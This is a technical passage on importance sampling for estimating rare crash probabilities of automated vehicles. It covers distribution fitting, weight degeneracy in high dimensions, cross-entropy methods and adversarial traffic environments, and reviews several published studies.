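The simulated cars may differ, so the fitted distributions may not account for the whole spread in the probabilities. The reductions are not a ranking of the methods either, because a fit with a thinner tail makes crashes rarer, which makes importance sampling look more efficient.

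### Two fits to the same German recordings

De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2025), in *Comparing Normalizing Flows with Kernel Density Estimation in Estimating Risk of Automated Driving Systems*, varied only the fit. They used 2,916 cut-ins from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways, and described each one by four numbers: the speeds of the two vehicles, the sideways speed of the one cutting in, and the gap between them. The vehicle under test was a driver model that researchers use as a benchmark for automated driving.

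Their first fit was a kernel density estimate, which places a small normal distribution of width h on every recording and averages them. The second was a normalizing flow, a neural network that turns standard normal noise z into realistic cut-ins x = f(z) through a series of reversible steps. Because f is reversible, its density can be computed exactly:

p̂(x) = φ(f⁻¹(x)) · |det ∂f⁻¹/∂x|,

where φ is the standard normal density in four dimensions and the determinant corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes space.

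The flow fit held-out recordings clearly better than the kernel estimate did once it had more than 30% of the data. On the most extreme of those recordings, the kernel estimate did better with 40% of the data or less, and the two were about equal with more. Yet the kernel estimate gave a collision probability roughly 40 times higher, so comparing the two on held-out data, even on its extremes, could not show which probability to believe.

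De Gelder and colleagues note that there is no ground truth to show which estimate is more accurate. Flows may give the tails too little probability, and kernel estimates may give them too much. With fewer recordings, the best kernel width h is larger, which spreads probability further beyond the data and raises the estimated collision probability.

The researchers repeated each test 50 times. With the full data set, the kernel-based estimates barely varied, because the fit was the same every time and the simulation added little noise. A tester who looked only at this spread would overestimate how precisely the collision probability was known.

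### An example with two tails

A small calculation shows how this happens. Suppose a tester has 1,000 recorded cut-ins with an average 1/T of 0.1 per second, and the car crashes whenever the time to collision T is one second or less, so that 1/T is at least 1. The tester could fit an exponential distribution with mean 0.1, or a generalised Pareto distribution with the same mean and a slightly heavier tail, for which the probability of exceeding y is (1 + 0.05y/0.095)⁻²⁰. The table shows how many cut-ins out of 1,000 each fit predicts above a given value of 1/T.

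| Value of 1/T | Exponential fit | Pareto fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 368 | 358 |
| 0.2 | 135 | 135 |
| 0.3 | 50 | 53 |
| 0.5 | 6.7 | 9.4 |
| 1.0 (crash) | 0.045 | 0.21 |

The count above 0.3 would vary by about 7 in either direction by chance, so 1,000 recordings would usually be too few to distinguish the two fits. But the crash probability is 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ under the first fit and 2.1 × 10⁻⁴, or 4.7 times higher, under the second.

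Zhao and colleagues faced this choice for 1/T. The two types of distribution differed by 0.23% on the criterion they used, and they picked the exponential for simplicity. But the criterion grows with the number of recordings, so a small percentage can still be a large difference. With this many lane changes, 0.23% could amount to hundreds of points, and a difference of ten normally counts as very strong evidence for the better-scoring distribution.

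### Testing the sensitivity by reweighting

A tester can measure this sensitivity without running the simulator again. The fitted distribution affects the estimate only through the weights, so a new fit p′ requires only new weights:

P̂′ = (1/n) Σ I(Xᵢ) p′(Xᵢ)/q(Xᵢ).

Runs that pass add nothing to the estimate under any fit, so the tester needs to keep only the conditions of each failure, their density under q, and the total number of runs.

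In the example, the cross-entropy method would choose an exponential proposal with mean 1.1 for the first fit, and about 4,000 of 10,000 runs would crash. With the original weights, the estimated crash probability has a relative standard error of 3.6%. Switching to the Pareto fit multiplies the weight of a crash at 1/T = 1 by 3.2 and that of a crash at 1/T = 1.3 by 8.2. The new estimate has a relative standard error of 3% if the tester excludes values of 1/T above 10. Without that cutoff, the Pareto tail would make the variance infinite. Both estimates use the same runs, so most of the noise cancels in their ratio, which has a relative standard error of about 1%. The difference between the two fits is therefore far larger than the sampling error, and more runs would not reduce that difference.

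The tester can reuse the same runs to study many other changes to the distribution, such as moving the cut points of a piecewise fit or letting short gaps and short times to collision occur together more often. The tester can also resample the recordings with replacement, refit the distribution to each resample and reweight the runs each time. The spread of the resulting crash probabilities shows how much uncertainty comes from having limited recordings, given the chosen type of distribution.

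Reweighting becomes unreliable when the new fit gives more probability to crashes that the proposal rarely produced. A few runs then carry most of the total weight, and the tester needs new runs from a proposal suited to the new fit. The tester also needs new runs to study anything the simulation left out. In the 2016 study the vehicle cutting in never brakes, so the tester cannot reweight those runs to estimate how often the automated car would hit one that does.

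## Keeping weights usable in high dimensions

The lane-change studies described each test with three or four numbers. A simulation of several interacting cars can have hundreds of random inputs. If the inputs are independent under both p and q, the weight of a run is a product with one factor for each input:

w(x) = [p₁(x₁)/q₁(x₁)] × … × [p_d(x_d)/q_d(x_d)].

In high dimensions, small mismatches between the proposal and the original distribution multiply until a few runs carry nearly all the weight. This is called weight degeneracy, and it can ruin an estimate even when the proposal produces many failures.

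### How the weights degenerate

Suppose that each of d inputs is standard normal and that the proposal samples each one with standard deviation σ. For one input, the mean squared weight is

∫ p(x)²/q(x) dx = σ²/√(2σ² − 1),

provided that σ² is above 1/2. Otherwise it is infinite. With d inputs, we raise this number to the power d. For σ = 1.1 it is 1.015, which looks harmless, but the table shows how it grows.

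| Change to every input | d = 10 | d = 100 | d = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean shifted by 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 148 |
| Standard deviation 1.1 | 1.2 | 4.6 | 2,100 |
| Standard deviation 0.9 | 1.3 | 17 | 1.4 million |
| Standard deviation 0.7 | infinite | infinite | infinite |

The mean weight is always 1, so a large mean square means that a few weights are very large. With σ = 1.1 and d = 500, a typical run has a weight of about 0.008, and about one run in 570 accounts for half of the total weight. A test with a few hundred runs will often contain none of these high-weight runs, and its estimate is then far too low.

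Importance weights can become unusable entirely because of inputs that don't affect failure. For example, suppose a system has 500 standard normal inputs and fails when the first one reaches 4. If the proposal centres the first input on 4 and leaves the others unchanged, estimating the failure probability with a 10% relative standard error takes about 450 runs, the same as with a single input. If the proposal also samples the other 499 inputs with standard deviation 1.1, it takes 1.1 million runs. With standard deviation 0.9, it takes about 750 million, more than 200 times as many as naive Monte Carlo.

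Fitting a proposal can accidentally shift the distribution of irrelevant inputs. If the tester fits the means to m equally weighted failures, the mean of each irrelevant input ends up about 1/√m from zero, and the mean squared weight grows by a factor of about exp(d/m). With d = 500 inputs, that factor is about 150 for 100 failures and 1.6 for 1,000. Fitting a full covariance matrix is even harder, because for 500 inputs it has 125,250 separate entries.

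### Where the samples lie

A standard normal sample in d dimensions lies about √d from the origin, and the standard deviation of this distance is about 0.7 however large d is. When d is 500, nearly all samples lie between 21 and 24 from the origin. Katafygiotis and Zuev (2008), in *Geometric insight into the challenges of solving high-dimensional reliability problems*, used this geometry to explain why importance sampling generally fails in high dimensions. They called the region the Important Ring, according to *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* (2022). Samples from a proposal with standard deviation 1.1 in each dimension lie about 24.6 from the origin, mostly outside the ring.

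Au and Beck (2002) had already found in *Importance Sampling in High Dimensions* that, for normal inputs, proposals built on design points still work as long as the covariance matrix stays close to the identity. Proposals built on random pre-samples, such as failures from an earlier batch of runs, generally do not work.

A design point 4 from the origin is far from the ring, but a normal proposal of the original width centred there produces samples about 22.7 from the origin, because the shift is almost perpendicular to most of them. A failure that the tester found by sampling already lies about 22.7 from the origin, so a normal proposal of the same width centred on it produces samples about 32 from the origin, with typical weights around 10⁻¹¹². Making this second proposal much narrower brings the samples back towards the ring but makes the variance of the weights infinite.

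The design point can also lose its meaning. Katafygiotis and Zuev question its significance for strongly nonlinear problems, and conclude that choosing a suitable fixed proposal for the general high-dimensional case is practically impossible. A slight curvature in every direction is enough to cause trouble. Let the score be

S(u) = u₁ + 0.004 (u₂² + … + u₅₀₀²),

with failure at 4. The design point has u₁ = 4 and zeros elsewhere, so the first-order estimate is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. But the sum of squares is nearly always close to 499 and adds about 2 to the score, so a run fails once u₁ passes about 2. The true P_F is 0.023, more than 700 times the first-order estimate. A proposal centred on the design point is still unbiased, but it needs about half as many runs as naive Monte Carlo, a poor return on the work of finding the point. *Implications of high-dimensional geometry for structural reliability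 analysis* accepts that the first-order method may work well in many high-dimensional engineering problems, but notes that it cannot reveal how accurate it is.

The standard second-order correction, which uses the curvature at the design point, overshoots here and gives 0.11, but such a correction can still supply a good proposal. *Geometry-informed importance sampling for rare events* (Wang, Katsevich and Tong, 2026) approximates the failure boundary by a quadratic surface at the design point. The method draws a normal sample along that surface, narrower or wider in each direction according to the curvature, and then adds an exponentially distributed step into the failure region. This extends the one-dimensional proposal that drew x as γ plus an exponential amount, and fixes that proposal's weakness. A small share of the samples steps the other way, so the proposal also covers failures that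 the quadratic surface leaves out, and the estimate stays unbiased.

If the approximation were exact and 90% of samples stepped into the failure region, the relative variance would be only 0.11. Wang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the squared relative error stays below a constant divided by n if the dimension is not too large for the rarity of the event and the shape of the boundary. The main term in their bound is proportional to d/β and to how quickly the curvature changes, where β is the distance to the design point. In experiments that included a portfolio-loss model and a diffusion equation, the relative variance was up to several orders of magnitude lower than with normal proposals, including ones fitted with the cross-entropy method. Their method also worked in much higher dimensions than the proof covers.

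The proof assumes normal inputs and a single nearest failure with a smooth boundary around it. The algorithm also needs the second derivatives at that point, and for a black-box controller with 500 inputs, a tester would have to estimate more than 100,000 of them.

### A highway simulator with about 500 inputs

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known attempt to use the cross-entropy method on a complete driving system. It handles the problem of high dimension by allowing the proposal distribution to change only slightly. Its photorealistic simulator models a two-kilometre stretch of Interstate 80 in California, where the car under test shares the road with five background vehicles. A neural network trained to imitate the drivers in US Department of Transportation recordings steers these vehicles.

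O'Kelly and colleagues trained several such networks and fitted a normal distribution to their parameters, so that each run could draw a slightly different driving style. The random inputs are the 404 parameters of the network's last layer and the values that set each vehicle's starting position, heading and speed, by their count about 500 in total. A run counts as dangerous when its smallest time to collision is at or below a threshold.

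The search could shift the mean of each network parameter by at most 0.01 and could not change the parameters' covariance. The starting conditions followed beta distributions, which cover a fixed interval. Their two shape parameters were both 2 in the input distribution, and the search had to keep them between 1.5 and 7. These limits were meant mainly to keep the weights numerically stable, and also to keep the background drivers realistic. The program computed the weights as logarithms, which stops tiny numbers from being rounded to zero but does not make the weights more even.

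In the first experiment, the car under test relied mainly on lidar, a laser range sensor. The search used 100 stages of 5,000 runs. The final proposal produced 3 to 10 times as many dangerous runs as naive Monte Carlo, and the variance was 2 to 16 times lower, depending on the threshold. The next table gives the estimated probabilities, in millionths, with standard errors.

| Time-to-collision threshold | Naive, 1.3 million runs | Cross-entropy, 100,000 runs | Naive, 100,000 runs |
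|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 19.8 ± 8.9 | 20 ± 14.1 |
| 0.15 | 80.6 ± 7.9 | 66.1 ± 15 | 100 ± 31.6 |
| 0.19 | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,080 ± 95 | 1,320 ± 115 |
| 0.20 | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,640 ± 140 | 1,850 ± 136 |

For equal numbers of runs, these standard errors imply a variance 2.5 times lower than naive Monte Carlo's at the first threshold, 4.4 times lower at the second, 1.5 times lower at the third and no lower at the fourth. But the search took another 500,000 runs. If naive Monte Carlo had used all 600,000, its standard error would have been smaller at every threshold in the table. A search this large is worthwhile only if the tester then draws many more runs from the proposal or studies much rarer events.

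The second experiment tested a network that steers from camera images. These simulations ran about 15 times slower, so the search used only 20 stages of 1,000 runs, with the settings from the first experiment. The proposal then produced up to 18 times as many dangerous runs as naive Monte Carlo. With 50,000 runs per method, the cross-entropy estimate was lower than the naive one at all four thresholds. At one threshold, the cross-entropy estimate was 190 ± 31 millionths, less than half the naive estimate of 432 ± 90 millionths.

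Across both experiments, the cross-entropy estimate was lower than the naive estimate at seven of the eight thresholds, using the larger naive sample where there was one. Estimates at neighbouring thresholds share the same runs, so this is weaker evidence than seven independent results would be. But uneven weights would produce this pattern, because most samples miss the rare run with a huge weight and so give an estimate that is too low.

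The limits on the search may not have been tight enough to prevent this. O'Kelly and colleagues report that the fitted distributions of the starting conditions had half the variance of the originals. Within their limits, a beta distribution can be that narrow only if one of its parameters is above 4. The mean squared weight is then infinite, because the proposal's density falls to zero too quickly at one end of the interval. The estimate's variance is also infinite if any dangerous runs start near that end.

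The proposal distribution boxed in the car under test and made the vehicles behind it 20% faster. Many of the dangerous runs were sideswipes, partly because the simulator measured time to collision from the centre of the car, which gave side contact a lower value than front or rear contact. O'Kelly and colleagues left methods that scale better with dimension to future work.

### Why fitting a covariance matrix takes so many runs

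Adapting the shape of a normal proposal requires an estimate of the covariance matrix of the failing conditions. In d dimensions, a moderate multiple of d unweighted samples is usually enough. Beh and colleagues prove that estimating it from weighted samples can require far more of them, because of the largest weight.

To see how, consider what one run adds to the estimate. A run at x with weight w adds about w·|x|²/(n·P_F) to the estimated variance in its own direction. Since |x|² is close to d, the run with the largest weight adds about

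M = (d/n) · max w / P_F.

The true variances stay bounded as d grows, so if M is large, the matrix has a direction of huge variance only because one run happened to land there. Beh and colleagues show that the relative error of the matrix goes to zero if M goes to zero, and grows without limit if M grows without limit. They call this sudden change a phase transition.

The size of the largest weight depends on λ, the smallest eigenvalue of the proposal's covariance matrix, which is the proposal's variance in its narrowest direction. The estimate is accurate if the number of runs, n, grows faster than d^(1/λ), where d is the number of inputs. A slower rate is not enough when the directions the proposal has narrowed are irrelevant to failure, and it may not be enough even when the proposal has narrowed exactly the direction that decides failure. Ignoring constants, 100 inputs require 10,000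 runs at λ = 0.5 and 100 million at λ = 0.25.

The theorem assumes that failure depends on a limited number of linear combinations of the inputs, and that the proposal differs from the input distribution in a limited number of directions. It also assumes that the failure probability P_F stays above some fixed positive value as the dimension d grows. If P_F shrinks toward zero as d grows, the theorem can still serve as a guide, but its guarantee no longer applies.

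Beh and colleagues therefore tested the idea on events that really are rare. They used a linear score with 100 inputs (P_F = 2.9 × 10⁻⁷), a quadratic score with 334 inputs (P_F = 6.6 × 10⁻⁶), and a finance score with 334 inputs (P_F = 1.8 × 10⁻⁶). Each fitting stage used 10,000 runs for the linear score and 5,000 for the others. The final estimate used 2,000 runs, and they repeated every test 200 times.

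They compared three versions of the cross-entropy method. One fitted the full covariance matrix. The other two changed the variance in a single direction and left it at 1 in all others. For that direction, one used the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue of the estimated covariance matrix, and the other used the estimated mean of the failures.

The full version and the smallest-eigenvalue version either failed to converge or had errors close to 100% on all three problems. The mean version was satisfactory on the linear and financial scores and much better than the others on the quadratic one, though still not good. With the smooth failure indicator, fitting the full matrix again worked badly. The mean was the better direction on the quadratic and financial scores, and the smallest-eigenvalue direction was slightly better on the linear one. In each comparison between directions, the better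 version's proposals had a larger smallest eigenvalue.

This is awkward for a method that fits the proposal in stages. In the linear test, the failures have a variance of only about 0.033 in the direction that matters. A proposal with the same variance would work well for the final estimate but would produce very poor samples for another round of fitting. A tester who wants extra refits at the final level should use a proposal wider than the fitted one.

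### Changing fewer directions

The weight has a factor of exactly 1 in any direction where the proposal matches the input distribution. Most remedies use this fact by changing the proposal only in some directions, and they differ in how they choose those directions.

The simplest remedy is to shift the means and leave the covariance unchanged, as Au and Beck recommend. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* does this with a mixture of normals centred on dominating points found with a trained neural network. The method needed over 600 times fewer samples than naive Monte Carlo on a traffic-sign classifier. It assumes that the network has learned the true shape of the failure region.

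Projecting onto the mean of the failures, as in the successful tests by Beh and colleagues, requires no gradient or second model. It assumes that a few linear combinations of the inputs determine whether the system fails, in which case the true mean lies in the space they span. A single line may be a poor choice if the estimate of the mean is noisy or if several failure modes lie in different directions.

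A tester with gradients can find more directions. *Cross-entropy-based importance sampling with failure-informed dimension reduction for rare event simulation* works as follows in each stage:

1. Replace the failure indicator with the smooth one, because the hard indicator has a gradient of zero almost everywhere.
2. Compute the gradient g of the logarithm of the smooth indicator at each sample.
3. Take the weighted average of the matrices g·gᵀ.
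4. Keep the eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, which are the directions in which the chance of failure changes most.
5. Fit a normal proposal in those directions, and sample all the others from the input distribution.

The eigenvalues also let the tester control the error from the discarded directions. The method assumes that the score responds mainly to a few directions, as often happens when a physical system smooths out its inputs. It also assumes that the tester has enough compute to calculate the gradients.

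*Large deviation theory-based adaptive importance sampling for rare events in high dimensions* (2022) points out that a poor choice of directions can greatly increase the variance but does not have to bias the result. However, the paper cannot prove zero bias for one variant of its own method.

Directional families instead represent each sample as a distance from the origin times a direction. In high dimensions the distance hardly varies, so the tester mainly has to fit the direction. The von Mises-Fisher distribution models the direction with a density proportional to exp(κ m·a), where a is the sampled direction, m is the preferred direction and κ sets how tightly samples cluster around m. It has far fewer parameters than a covariance matrix. The cluster is usually very wide. In the example with 500 inputs and failure at u₁ = 4, a typical failure lies about 79 degrees from the design point's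 direction.

The plain von Mises-Fisher mixture needs many samples and does worse in low dimensions, where distance from the origin matters. The von Mises-Fisher-Nakagami mixture also fits a Nakagami distribution to that distance, which includes the exact distribution for normal inputs as a special case. Both mixtures assume that failures cluster around a manageable number of directions. The failure-informed paper puts the practical limit of such families within the cross-entropy method at around a hundred inputs.

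Finally, the tester can decide in advance to alter the distributions of only a few inputs. In a braking test, the tester might change those of the gap and the speeds but draw sensor noise from its usual distribution, so that the noise doesn't add a factor to the weight at every time step. This requires no gradients, but it assumes that the chosen inputs largely determine whether the system fails. If at most one run in 50 fails even under the worst values of those inputs, the relative variance cannot fall below 49, and a 10% relative standard error takes at least 4,900 runs. For a failure probability of one in a million, naive Monte Carlo would still need about 20,000 times as many.

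## Steering simulated traffic over whole drives

A tester can choose which inputs to alter during the run. In a long drive, few decisions by other drivers affect whether the vehicle under test crashes, and which ones matter depends on where all the vehicles are at that moment. Researchers at the University of Michigan have built a series of simulated environments on this principle. The background vehicles drive normally nearly all the time, but occasionally one makes a dangerous manoeuvre when that could cause a crash.

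### The weight of a drive

Let s(k) be the positions and speeds of all vehicles at time step k, and let u(k) be the manoeuvres of the background vehicles. The simulator draws u(k) from p(u(k) | s(k)), the vehicle under test responds, and the simulator computes the next state. The proposal changes only how the simulator draws u(k). The terms for the starting positions, the physics and the vehicle's own software are the same under p and q, so they cancel and leave

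w = ∏ p(u(k) | s(k)) / q(u(k) | s(k)),

with one ratio per time step.

Small changes compound quickly in this product. Suppose each background vehicle brakes hard with probability 0.01 at each decision, and the proposal raises this to 0.02. The mean squared weight for one decision is 0.01²/0.02 + 0.99²/0.98, or about 1.0051. At 32 metres per second, a car covers 400 metres in 12.5 seconds. If eight nearby vehicles each make ten decisions per second, the weight over that distance has 1,000 factors and a mean square of about 160. Over 25 kilometres, it has 62,500 factors and a mean square of about 10¹³⁸.

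Now suppose the proposal alters only three decisions but raises the probability of hard braking from 0.01 to 0.5 in each. The mean squared weight is then 1.96³, or about 7.5, however long the drive is.

### Finding the critical moments

Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, alter at most one background vehicle at a time. For each possible manoeuvre u, they multiply its probability in ordinary traffic by its "challenge" c(s, u), the estimated probability that it leads to a crash with the vehicle under test:

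V(u | s) = p(u | s) · c(s, u).

Adding up V over all of a vehicle's manoeuvres gives its criticality C(s). A moment is critical if some vehicle's criticality exceeds a threshold, which can be zero. The most critical vehicle then draws its manoeuvre from

q(u | s) = ε p(u | s) + (1 − ε) V(u | s)/C(s),

where ε is between 0 and 1. The other vehicles keep to p, as does every vehicle at uncritical moments, so all their ratios equal one.

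The following example uses ε = 0.5 and a vehicle with three options:

| Manoeuvre | Probability in traffic | Challenge | Probability under the proposal | Ratio p/q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0.989 | 0 | 0.4945 | 2 |
| Brake hard | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.0883 | 0.113 |
| Cut in | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.4172 | 0.0024 |

The term V/C follows the same rule as the agent of Xu and colleagues, which makes a disturbance more likely in proportion to the risk it creates. The term ε p keeps every ordinary manoeuvre possible and limits each ratio to at most 1/ε, which protects against errors in the estimated challenge.

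The challenge depends on how the vehicle under test would react, which the tester does not know when the vehicle is a black box. Feng and colleagues therefore used a simple driving model, called a surrogate, in place of the vehicle. For car-following, they computed the challenge by reinforcement learning, which took about 20 minutes on a desktop computer. For other situations, they used the surrogate to predict the vehicle's next move and averaged the car-following values that could result.

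The distribution p came from recordings of highway driving in Michigan, in daylight on dry roads. At each one-second step, a background vehicle chose among 33 manoeuvres: a lane change to either side or one of 31 accelerations. The environment altered about six decisions per mile, fewer than 2% of those made by nearby vehicles.

They tested two simulated vehicles on 400-metre drives. Each test continued until the half-width of the confidence interval fell to 30% of the estimate. For a vehicle built from standard traffic formulas, this took 87,400 drives instead of 43.9 million. For a vehicle trained by deep reinforcement learning, it took 23,200 instead of 141 million.

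Feng and colleagues prove that the variance has two parts. The first depends on how well the proposal fits the altered decisions. The second remains if other inputs also affect whether the vehicle crashes. The proof assumes that the altered decisions are independent of everything else, but in a simulated drive, earlier events determine which decisions the environment alters.

Long drives also bring back the problem of compounding weights. At six or seven alterations per mile, a 25-kilometre drive contains about 100 critical moments. With ε = 0.5, a drive in which the critical vehicle makes a harmless manoeuvre at every one would have a weight of 2¹⁰⁰.

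### Training a network to steer the traffic

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, replaced the fixed mixture with a neural network. The criticality measure still selects the vehicle and the dangerous manoeuvre. The network takes the positions and speeds as input and sets the probability of that manoeuvre between 0.001 and 0.999. The vehicle's other manoeuvres share the remaining probability in their usual proportions. The network can therefore raise the dangerous manoeuvre's probability a lot at one critical moment and hardly at all at another.

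The training reward comes directly from the variance of the estimate. For a given P_F, that variance depends only on the mean of I(x)w(x)² under the proposal q. If another density b generates the training drives, this mean can be rewritten as

∫ I(x) p(x)²/q(x) dx = E_b[I(x) · p(x)/q(x) · p(x)/b(x)].

The network's reward for a drive is the negative of the expression in square brackets, so maximising the average reward minimises the variance. Feng and colleagues also rescale the reward and clip it to between −100 and 100, so a crash with a very large weight counts for less in training than in the variance.

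Ordinary reinforcement learning fails here because almost every drive is uneventful. After each drive, the algorithm adjusts the network for every decision it made, according to how the drive ended. If no manoeuvre at a step could have changed the outcome, the adjustment for that step is noise with a mean of zero. Feng and colleagues discard these uncritical steps and connect the critical ones. They prove that this doesn't change the mean of the adjustment or increase its variance. If the noise is equally large at critical and uncritical steps, the variance falls at least in proportion to the share of steps kept.

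They compared the two kinds of training on a simpler task, in which a network controlled eight vehicles and earned a reward for each crash. The new method discarded 80.5% of the drives completely and 99.3% of all time steps. The network trained this way learned to cause crashes, while one trained with the same algorithm on all the data made no progress.

The basic test of the full method used 400-metre drives on a two-lane highway. Naive Monte Carlo needed 190 million drives to reach a 30% half-width, while the trained environment needed about 91,000 on average. The vehicle crashed in 3.21 × 10⁻³ of drives in the trained environment and 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ of drives in ordinary traffic, so the average weight of a crash was about 1/20,000. With equal weights for all crashes, about 9,300 drives would have been enough, so the uneven weights made the test about ten times longer.

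Weighted results also matched ordinary traffic for types of crash, impact speeds and near misses, within the precision of the test. On a three-lane highway, Feng and colleagues varied the length of the drive:

| Length of drive | Naive drives | Drives in trained environment | Reduction | Total distance in trained environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m | 100 million | 44,000 | 2,300 times | 18,000 km |
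| 2 km | 25 million | 17,000 | 1,500 times | 34,000 km |
| 4 km | 9.4 million | 4,500 | 2,100 times | 18,000 km |
| 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times | 45,000 km |

Naive Monte Carlo needs roughly 40 million kilometres regardless of drive length. The trained environment needed more than twice as much distance for 25-kilometre drives as for 400-metre drives, a modest increase given how quickly importance weights can compound.

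### Why the network must not generate its own training drives

Feng and colleagues tried on-policy training, which uses the current proposal to generate the training drives. Crashes became much more frequent during training, but the resulting environment underestimated the crash rate.

For example, suppose one kind of crash has a probability of 10⁻⁷ in ordinary traffic. If the proposal makes it happen in one drive in a thousand, each such crash has a weight of 10⁻⁴, and together they add 10⁻¹¹ to the mean square. If the proposal makes it happen in one drive in a billion, the weight is 100 and the contribution is 10⁻⁵, a million times more. But a million on-policy training drives would almost certainly contain no such crash, so the network would receive no penalty for it. Since crashes earn negative rewards and safe drives earn zero, the network can learn to make the crashes that are hardest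 to estimate too rare to appear in training.

Feng and colleagues therefore kept the density b fixed throughout training. At critical moments, b makes the dangerous manoeuvre with probability 0.01 and otherwise follows ordinary traffic. Crashes to which the network gives too little probability still appear in the training data, and their large values of p/q produce large penalties. They prove that the best b is proportional to q₀²/q, where q₀ is the zero-variance proposal and q is the current one, so the best training data contain more of the crashes that q produces too rarely.

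### From simulation to test tracks

Feng and colleagues also tested a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving system. The car drove alone on a track while a simulator sent it the positions of virtual vehicles by radio. The estimate reached the 30% half-width after 156 tests on a highway track and 117 on an urban track called Mcity. Naive Monte Carlo would have needed 25 million tests on the highway track and 21 million on the urban track.

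These reductions are about a hundred times larger than those in the simulations, but they apply to a simpler traffic model. The researchers expected the full model to require about 10,000 loops of the track, so they replaced it with randomised versions of standard traffic formulas. The car received the other vehicles' positions directly, so the tests could not reveal failures to detect those vehicles.

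The study leaves out much of what makes driving difficult. Feng and colleagues cite a six-layer description of a driving scene: road geometry, road furniture and rules, temporary changes, moving objects, environmental conditions and digital information. They mainly covered road geometry and moving objects, and left weather to future work. An estimate from this environment therefore cannot include crashes caused by rain obscuring a sensor.

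### The 2026 Driving Intelligence Test

The traffic model in these studies came from recordings of ordinary driving, which contain very few crashes. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, add human error to the model and calibrate it to crash statistics. At each time step, a simulated driver has a small probability of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. Different kinds of error lead to different crashes, such as collisions after a dangerous cut-in or after a driver runs a red light.

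The calibration multiplies the base probability of each kind of error i by a factor fᵢ and predicts the frequency of each crash type j as

R̂ⱼ = Σᵢ Aⱼᵢ fᵢ,

where Aⱼᵢ is the contribution of error i to crash type j. An optimiser picks factors between 0.5 and 2 that bring these predictions as close as possible to the recorded frequencies. The researchers then run the simulation again and repeat the fit, because crash rates are proportional to error rates only for small changes.

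The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), reports 2.93 × 10⁻⁶ crashes per mile in the calibrated traffic, compared with 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ in Michigan records, and treats the agreement as confirmation that the model is realistic. But the calibration aims to reproduce recorded crash frequencies, so the agreement is weak evidence about anything else. Different combinations of errors could produce the same frequencies. The records also describe crashes between human drivers, who may make different mistakes around an automated car that stops unexpectedly.

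Liu and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe, the latest version of Autoware, on a simulated lap of Mcity with intersections and roundabouts. After about 3,500 laps and 936 hours of computing, they estimated 3.01 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, or one every 330 miles, which is about 1,000 times the human rate. Naive Monte Carlo would reach a 30% half-width after about 10,000 miles at that crash rate, but would need about 10 million miles for a car as safe as a human driver. The result therefore gives little evidence of how well the method works when crashes are really rare.

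It also differs greatly from the 2023 Mcity figure of about one crash in 700,000 tests, which is implied by the 21 million naive tests quoted that year. Both the software and the traffic model had changed, so we cannot tell from the two results how much each contributed to the difference.

The test also found specific faults. In one roundabout, a vehicle that intruded slightly into the car's path made the software replan its route and get stuck. The developers fixed this after Liu and colleagues reported it. The car also kept going when aggressive drivers entered a roundabout without giving way, which led to several crashes. In a third case, the car stopped in an intersection for a vehicle facing a red light, because its prediction software ignored traffic signals. As in 2023, the tests bypassed perception and gave the software the true positions of other vehicles.

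The weights in this test are hard to check from the published description. The text of Part I describes the same weighted average as the 2021 paper, but its printed formula omits the ordinary-traffic term and sets ε to 3,000. The probabilities from that formula do not add up to one.

### Proposals that depend on the state

Delecki and colleagues let the proposal change the disturbance at every time step and do not use a criticality measure. A neural network takes the current state and outputs the mean and covariance of a normal distribution for the next disturbance. The proposal starts as a copy of the input distribution, and the network learns where to depart from it.

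Their method keeps a set of runs that gradually comes to resemble the failures:

1. Draw new runs from the current proposal, and store their scores and weights.
2. Compare each new run with one in the set. Multiply each run's weight by a smooth failure indicator, and replace the old run with probability min(1, new value/old value).
3. Adjust the network to make the disturbances in the updated set more likely.
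4. After a fixed number of rounds, average the weighted failures from all the stored runs.

Each stored run keeps the weight for the proposal that generated it, so the average remains unbiased.

In one experiment, a controller tries to keep a pendulum upright while random torques push it. The controller fails if the pendulum tilts more than 45 degrees to either side. The baseline, a version of the cross-entropy method that used the same proposal in every state, learned to push in only one direction, so it found only one of the two failure modes. The state-dependent proposal learned to push the pendulum further in whichever direction it was already leaning.

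Delecki and colleagues ran ten trials of 50,000 runs on each of four problems. The table gives the average error, with the spread between trials in brackets.

| Problem | Random inputs | Cross-entropy, same proposal in every state | State-dependent proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 20 | −54% (5%) | −4% (6%) |
| Car and pedestrian | 500 | −22% (11%) | −2% (13%) |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 40 | −18% (50%) | −5% (27%) |
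| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 1,200 | +63% (175%) | +6% (10%) |

On the pendulum, the cross-entropy estimates agreed closely with one another but were about half the true value, as we would expect if the method missed one of two equally likely failure modes. For the F-16, the state-dependent proposal increased the error in the measured roll angle just before the aircraft should pull up, which delayed the manoeuvre.

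Errors of a few per cent in the last column are too small to interpret. The reference values came from ten million naive runs, which would include only about 200 pendulum failures, so the pendulum's reference value would have a relative standard error of about 7%. The failure probabilities, between 2 and 7 in 100,000, were far higher than the crash probabilities in the highway studies.

### When the criticality measure overlooks a danger

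Because every manoeuvre possible in ordinary traffic remains possible, Feng and colleagues' estimates are unbiased for their traffic model even if the criticality measure is wrong, though a single test can still be far off.

Suppose the measure indicates no danger at the moments that lead to half of all crashes. Traffic then behaves normally at those moments, so the overlooked crashes happen only at their natural rate. In the basic highway case, a test of 91,000 drives would contain 0.007 such crashes on average. More than 99% of tests would include none of them and yield about half the true crash rate, with a misleadingly narrow interval. In the remaining tests, a single such crash with a weight near one would make the estimate about 70 times too high.

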